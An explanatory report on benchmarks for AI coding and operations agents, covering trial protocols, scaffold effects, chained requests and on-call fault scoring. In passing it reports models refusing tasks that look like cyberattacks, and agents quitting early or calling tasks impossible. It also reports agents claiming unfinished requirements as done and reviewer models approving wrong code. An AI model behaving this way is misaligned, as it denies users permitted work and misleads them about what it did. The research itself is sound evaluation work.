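Fu and colleagues' protocol for Incident-Arena separates the agent's failures from failures of the test setup. The agent's one-hour limit includes installing its scaffold but not starting the cluster. Fu and colleagues decided before the evaluation that the harness would repeat a trial only if the infrastructure or the harness itself caused the failure. Without such a rule, an evaluator might repeat only the disappointing trials. Rerunning every failure once would make a true pass rate of 50% look like 75%.

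Timeouts and bad repairs still count as failures. Models sometimes refuse a task because it resembles a cyberattack. The harness retries the task up to three times, then counts a failure if the model still refuses. Fu and colleagues also publish the type of virtual machine and the version of each scaffold, and identify every image by its digest.

These rules don't remove every outside influence. In more than a third of Muse Spark 1.3's failures, the model never declared that it had finished, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its provider not supplying enough capacity. Timeouts count against the model, so its score partly reflects the provider's service. That is fair when judging how well the product works today, but misleading as a measure of the model's ability. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly under heavy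 traffic. It has not measured the effect, but it suggests spreading runs over several days.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count a trial that produces no result. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) reran an automated diagnosis method called TraceRCA on 90 recorded incidents, and it crashed on 17. Its accuracy was 53% over all 90 incidents, but the published figure was 66%, which they could reproduce only by leaving out the crashes. If the method caused the crash, the trial should stay in the total.

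Others can check such decisions only if the evaluator keeps good records. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) records the task definition, image digest, model, prompt, verifier version and random seed of each run, along with its errors, retries and timings. It excludes incomplete runs from the published results and records the reason. For a live system, the evaluator should also save the measurements behind the verdict. Unlike an old code patch, a repaired cluster can't be tested again once the harness has deleted it.

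Small omissions can matter. One collection of incidents that Hu and colleagues examined includes two versions of its metrics. On a demonstration shop, the method CIRCA was 31.5 points more accurate than its rival RCD with one version and 9.6 points less accurate with the other.

### One model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can affect a score more than changing the model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in another scaffold, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-Preview, a model trained in R2E-Gym and unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark, resolved 31.4% in the minimal scaffold and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead therefore shrank from 32.1 points in the minimal scaffold to 0.5 points in R2E-Gym.

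Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far such effects limit rankings. They define the reliability of a model ranking as

*R* = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*a* + *E*/(*na*)).

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *T* and *S* measure how much the models' relative advantages change between tasks and between scaffolds, respectively, and *E* is the remaining variation. The benchmark has *n* tasks and *a* scaffolds. As *n* grows, *T*/*n* and the last term approach zero, but *S*/*a* stays the same.

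On nine agent benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even unlimited additional tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Evaluators comparing models should therefore test each one in several scaffolds.

Fu and colleagues ran most models in scaffolds made by the models' developers, so Incident-Arena ranks combinations of model and scaffold, which suits a buyer choosing between products. But a model's scores on Incident-Arena and SREGym can't be compared as if only the tasks differed. Incident-Arena allows an hour and SREGym allows 30 minutes, and scaffolds use different amounts of computation within the limit. Clark and colleagues report that on SREGym without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed an average of 1.47 million tokens per run in Claude Code and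 812,000 in Stratus.

### Averages that hide the best method for one system

Operations benchmarks often average results across several applications, but an engineer usually wants a tool for one. Hu and colleagues ran 16 diagnosis methods, none of them language-model agents, on 11 applications or traffic scenarios from three benchmark families. On an additional set of recordings, CIRCA had the highest average accuracy of the published methods, at 66.3%. On the Train Ticket application, however, CIRCA reached 54.4%, while SimpleRCA reached 80.0%.

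Hu and colleagues compare a method's average lead with the spread of that lead, its standard deviation across systems. The same method won on every system in 14 of 15 comparisons where the lead was larger than the spread, but in only 2 of 8 where it was smaller. If the spread were published, readers could use it to judge whether a lead holds across the systems tested. It did not help predict the winner on a new system. When the researchers held out one system at a time, the ranking from the others was wrong in 4 of 19 decisions with a large lead and 4 of 17 with a small one.

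Hardy and colleagues nevertheless recommend pooling. They estimate that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. An average suits their aim of finding models that do well across many kinds of work, but someone choosing a tool for one system needs the separate results. An evaluator can serve both purposes by publishing the outcome of every case. However, Hu and colleagues found that none of the 21 papers whose released files they could obtain had published enough to recompute all its main comparisons.

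### The price of another trial

Repeating a code benchmark is fairly quick. On Epoch AI's computer, ten passes through SWE-bench Verified would take about as long as running each Incident-Arena task twice, though the difference would be smaller with today's longer code tasks.

Model fees add to the cost of the machines. An Incident-Arena trial with GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 on average, and all 3,000 trials cost about $7,400, judging by the published averages.

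After three to five trials per task, spending money on new tasks would usually improve precision more than spending it on repeat trials. With the variation seen for GPT-6 Astra, 40 tasks with three trials each would give an interval of about 13 points either way, compared with 16 points for the current 20 tasks. This would take 120 trials instead of 300, but someone would first have to build 20 more live tasks, which is a lot of work.

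## What changes when tasks follow one another or overlap?

A harness normally deletes the environment after each task, so an agent doesn't have to build on its own mistakes. Suppose an agent adds discounts to a shop's ordering program but rounds some of them wrongly, and the tests don't catch the error. A benchmark would start the next task from code without the error, but at a company the next request might be for a monthly sales report, which would be wrong too. An agent given a single task is also told that something needs doing and has no other work to prioritize, whereas an engineer on call has to notice problems in a stream of alerts and decide which to deal with first.

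Some benchmarks from 2026 do not reset the environment between tasks. The coding benchmarks give the agent a series of requests on one codebase. In operations, SRE-Marathon leaves the agent in charge of a running application while new faults keep arriving.

### Twenty requests on one codebase

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, introduce BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. They build the chains as follows:

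1. A script looks for runs of consecutive commits that change both tests and source code. A run becomes a request if its new tests are fail-to-pass tests.
2. A language model writes the instruction from the new tests, with the help of commit messages and issues.
3. Two models attempt each request from the developers' code without seeing the tests. Between them they solved 78% of the requests. For the rest, the builders use models to look for behaviour that the tests demand but the instruction omits. They then rewrite the instruction or keep the request as hard but fair.
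4. Models from three families compare each instruction with its hidden tests until all three accept the same text.
5. The builders join 20 consecutive requests into a chain and freeze its dependencies in an offline image. They keep the chain only if the developers' own changes pass every hidden test at every stage.

The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, with the code as it left it after the previous request. When it submits its work, a grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent isn't told the result or that the requests form a chain, and it receives the next request whether or not the tests pass. A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test in the chain.

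*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 100 change requests an agent can handle before it fails. A test that ends at the first failure measures endurance, but it can't show how a mistake affects later work.

### How far does a mistake spread?

On average, the ten agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (66.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39.2%).

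The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't show that mistakes spread, because the first figure counts requests and the second counts chains. If an agent completed each request with a probability of 0.95, regardless of what came before, it would get through a whole chain without a mistake in

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of cases. In the experiment, agents did so in just under 40% of attempts. The 51% also includes chains in which the agent repaired its mistakes before the end.

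Better evidence comes from how often agents completed a request when earlier ones were still failing:

| Model | No earlier request failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

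Some of this decline comes from the requests themselves, since a chain with several failures probably contains harder ones. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had agents attempt requests that followed a mistake, starting either from their own faulty code or from the developers' code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower with the developers' code, so the mistakes did make later work harder. When all earlier requests had passed their tests, agents did only about one point worse on their own code than on the developers', so who had written the code mattered much less.

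Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model. In 23% to 43% of attempts, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request.

Chains also magnify the effect of flawed tests. If 1% of requests had a test that rejects correct solutions, about 18% of 20-request chains (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one such test. For 16% of the chains, none of the ten agents succeeded on the first attempt. These chains may simply be hard, but flaws in fewer than 1% of requests would be enough to explain the failures. Auditors found far higher flaw rates in SWE-Bench Pro, and no person has yet reviewed BOBA-Bench's instructions.

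### What is one correction worth?

In another experiment, after each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one attempt at a repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points. But the agents were making repairs without knowing what was wrong, and they sometimes broke working tests. The share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

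More detailed feedback helped more than repeated feedback. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. Wrongly rejecting correct submissions did little harm if it was rare. When it happened to one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two points.

The 59% holds only if someone notices every failure, and a user without hidden tests might not. A second agent could review the work, but when each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, they were right 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. However, an agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, so the sample lacked the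 mistakes that agents easily catch. Reviewers might do better on ordinary work in progress.

### Scattered requirements and very long tasks

BOBA-Bench's instructions are designed to be complete. At a company, an agent may first have to find out what people want. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in which the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, as well as documents and old chats, and some of the evidence conflicts.

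Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only seven and eight assignments, respectively. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, and a single failed test fails the assignment. When GPT-6 Astra received every requirement at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. The 16-point gain therefore measures the effect of scattered requirements better than the completion rate does, since the completion rate mostly reflects the size of the work.

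Claude Opus 5.5 missed requirements at several stages. On average, it addressed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It failed to follow up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. A language model plays all the colleagues, whereas real ones might remind the agent or volunteer what they know.

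Developers may also interrupt one task to work on another. *Switch-SWE* (2026) keeps an agent in one continuous session with five copies of code, each holding a different unfinished task, and makes it switch between them. It compares the agent's work on one of the tasks with an uninterrupted run, which isolates the effect of switching.

A single task can also be long enough for early mistakes to affect later work. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents have 2 to 10 hours for jobs such as rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language or building a copy of Slack. *SWE-Marathon* estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours. None of the 13 combinations of scaffold and model succeeded in more than 30% of attempts, even with the newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, stopped early or declared the task impossible. Each job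 gets only one verdict, at the end, so the score can't show when a mistake happened or how much later work it spoiled. BOBA-Bench can show this because it checks the work after every request.

### Ninety minutes on call

Tian and colleagues built SRE-Marathon around a live application (Online Boutique, Train Ticket or Astronomy Shop), with simulated customers using it throughout. About sixty faults arrive in the first hour, and the arrival rate is four times as high at the end of that hour as at the start. No new faults arrive in the following half hour. Up to 11 faults are active at once.

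The mix of faults follows a 2022 study by Ghosh and colleagues of severe incidents at a large cloud service:

| Type of fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 27.0% |
| Failure of a service that others depend on | 16.4% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Deployment | 13.2% |
| Wrong configuration | 12.5% |
| Database or network | 10.5% |
| Authentication | 4.6% |

Many of the bugs arrive as ordinary software updates. In one, a developer appears to have added a check on prices, but the check reads only the whole-number part, so the shop rejects any price below a dollar. The update passes the service's unit tests and goes out through the normal release process. The agent can roll back to the previous version or write and release a fix.

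Tian and colleagues test each of these changes on a running system before adding it to the catalogue. They compare the five minutes before the change with the five minutes after it. The expected error message must appear only after the change, and the fault must cause a minimum number of errors or a restart. They also confirm that removing the fault restores the service. But they test each fault alone, so one fault may still hide another during a run.

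Every two minutes, the harness starts the agent and lets it run for up to 110 seconds. Nobody tells the agent that a fault has occurred. It receives the full history of alerts and its saved notes, and has to work out which alerts belong together. This is often ambiguous, since 47% of the alerts on Train Ticket and 76% on Online Boutique fit more than one active fault. The agent can then read telemetry and source code, restart or roll back services, change settings and release patches.

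### The Marathon-Score

The harness records the faults, alerts and telemetry, along with the agent's reports and everything the agent does to the system. Tian and colleagues seal this record and then calculate the score from it without a judging model, so other researchers can recompute the score without running the cluster again.

For each fault, the score rewards up to three steps:

- The agent has *correlated* the fault (*a* = 1) if it has grouped at least one of the fault's alerts into an incident. Each incident can count for only one fault, so an agent gains little by putting all alerts into one.
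- It has *located* the fault (*b* = 1) if it names exactly the right service and the right faulty item, such as a setting or a code change.
- It has *repaired* the fault (*c* = 1) if its action restores the service and the service stays healthy until the harness withdraws the fault. If users never saw a failure, the faulty item itself must be correct again.

With *N* faults, the score is

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3,

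where the sum runs over all faults. The value of *d* is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. The products mean that a repair earns nothing unless the agent has also correlated and located the fault.

Suppose there are 60 faults and the agent correlates 30, locates 12 of those and repairs 1 of those 12, with no forbidden operation. The score is

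100 × (30 + 12 + 1) / (3 × 60) = 100 × 43/180 ≈ 23.9.

Without the repair, the score would still be 23.3. An agent that correlated every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3, so a respectable score doesn't show that an agent can repair anything.

The results bear this out. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The table gives six methods, each with the model that scored higher:

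| Method | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

The best method, Keep-agent, groups most alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once every two minutes for a diagnosis and a plan. Runbook, which came second and had the highest repair rate, uses no language model. It looks up each alert in a table and carries out one scripted action, such as a rollback. Only Keep-agent completed all three steps for any fault, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna.

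Tian and colleagues also compared the number of failed or slow user requests with the number in a run on the same schedule where nobody intervened. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users were worse off than with no agent. Small differences mean little, because one version of ORBIT appeared to reduce the harm by 7% even though ORBIT never changed the system.

### Why did so few repairs succeed?

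Agents had a repair rate of at most 2.4% in SRE-Marathon, compared with up to 78.5% for single failures in SREGym. Overlapping faults explain some of the difference, but SRE-Marathon also imposes limits that most engineers don't face.

The faults arrive much faster than in a normal hour of operation. Ghosh and colleagues' study supplies the mix of faults, not the rate, which Tian and colleagues chose to create pressure. They also ran the ReAct agent with fewer faults:

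| Faults per run | Correlated | Located | Repaired | All three steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

The agent could evidently repair many of these faults when it had fewer at once. But the shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time to repair it, so we can't tell from the table how much fewer faults helped and how much the extra time did.

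More time would probably help the agent a lot. In the main experiment, the harness withdraws each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, which gives the agent two to six turns. Most alerts fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, and the agent may then have to wait almost two minutes for its next turn. A four-minute fault could leave it with one turn to find the cause and repair it. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried three changes that didn't help. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the harness withdrew the fault, which didn't leave the service enough time to recover. In a real outage, the rollback would probably have worked.

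A turn in SRE-Marathon is shorter than the median of 3.3 minutes that agents in Incident-Arena took to reach their first correct action. An agent can save notes between turns, but with most methods it loses the rest of its reasoning.

SRE-Marathon also used inexpensive models to keep each run below $8. On SREGym, the Stratus agent repaired almost twice as many failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5, so a stronger model might raise SRE-Marathon's repair rates considerably.

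Time and cost don't explain every failure. Most methods directed more than half of their actions at a service with an active fault, but they usually chose the wrong remedy. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 targeted faults it never repaired. The low repair rate is therefore good evidence that cheap models in short turns can't keep up with this many faults, but weak evidence of how the best agents would handle an ordinary shift.

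The ranking is also uncertain, because each method ran only once per application, on one schedule. When Tian and colleagues ran ReAct on Astronomy Shop with three different schedules, it scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3, although the second run also used a different cluster.

### Which pattern of work should an environment imitate?

A chain of 20 requests or an hour with sixty faults is harder than a single task, but not necessarily more realistic. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions of developers using coding agents in JetBrains' programming tools. About half contained a single user message, a third contained three or more, and only about a tenth contained more than eight.

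Developers also asked for a wider range of work than benchmarks contain. Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks but well under half of the developers' messages. The other messages included questions and requests to plan, review code or run something, and developers often switched between these within a session. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model sorted the messages and three such models agreed on only 76% of the labels, but the gap is probably too large to be a labelling error.

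Slinko and colleagues found different mixes of requests in three public collections from other groups of users, two of which had far more requests to run commands. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report that in one of the three, *SWE-chat*, agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of sessions, while people wrote all of it in 25%. BOBA-Bench's unattended chains are much more like the sessions where agents wrote the code. Even so, a chain is closer to weeks of separate requests than to one conversation, because each request starts a new conversation.

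Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single pattern is realistic for everyone, and that builders should name the users they have in mind and measure how those users work. They propose a score for how closely a benchmark matches:

100 × ∛(*S*_L × *S*_T × *S*_R).

The three values measure how closely the benchmark matches real sessions in length, types of request and the order of those types. Each runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). SWE-Bench Pro scores 0 against sessions of at least three messages because all its tasks have one message. Splitting the instructions into three messages raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raises it to 77.8.

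On 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, splitting the instruction into several messages roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the share of tasks solved. More messages alone are therefore unlikely to explain the failures in BOBA-Bench, where an agent starts each request with no memory of the previous ones and a mistake at any step can make the whole chain fail.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 sessions, cites earlier evidence that developers rarely specify tasks upfront and refine their requests as they go. This evidence supports the short instructions in SWE-CoWork, though a developer who answers questions in the same session is easier to consult than six colleagues.

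Rare requests almost disappear from a test that matches the usual pattern. Slinko and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for rare requests that could do serious harm, such as commands that delete data. Operations benchmarks could be divided the same way. One test could use the normal rate and mix of faults from a company's incident records, and another could use an hour like SRE-Marathon's to test how an agent copes when too much fails at once.
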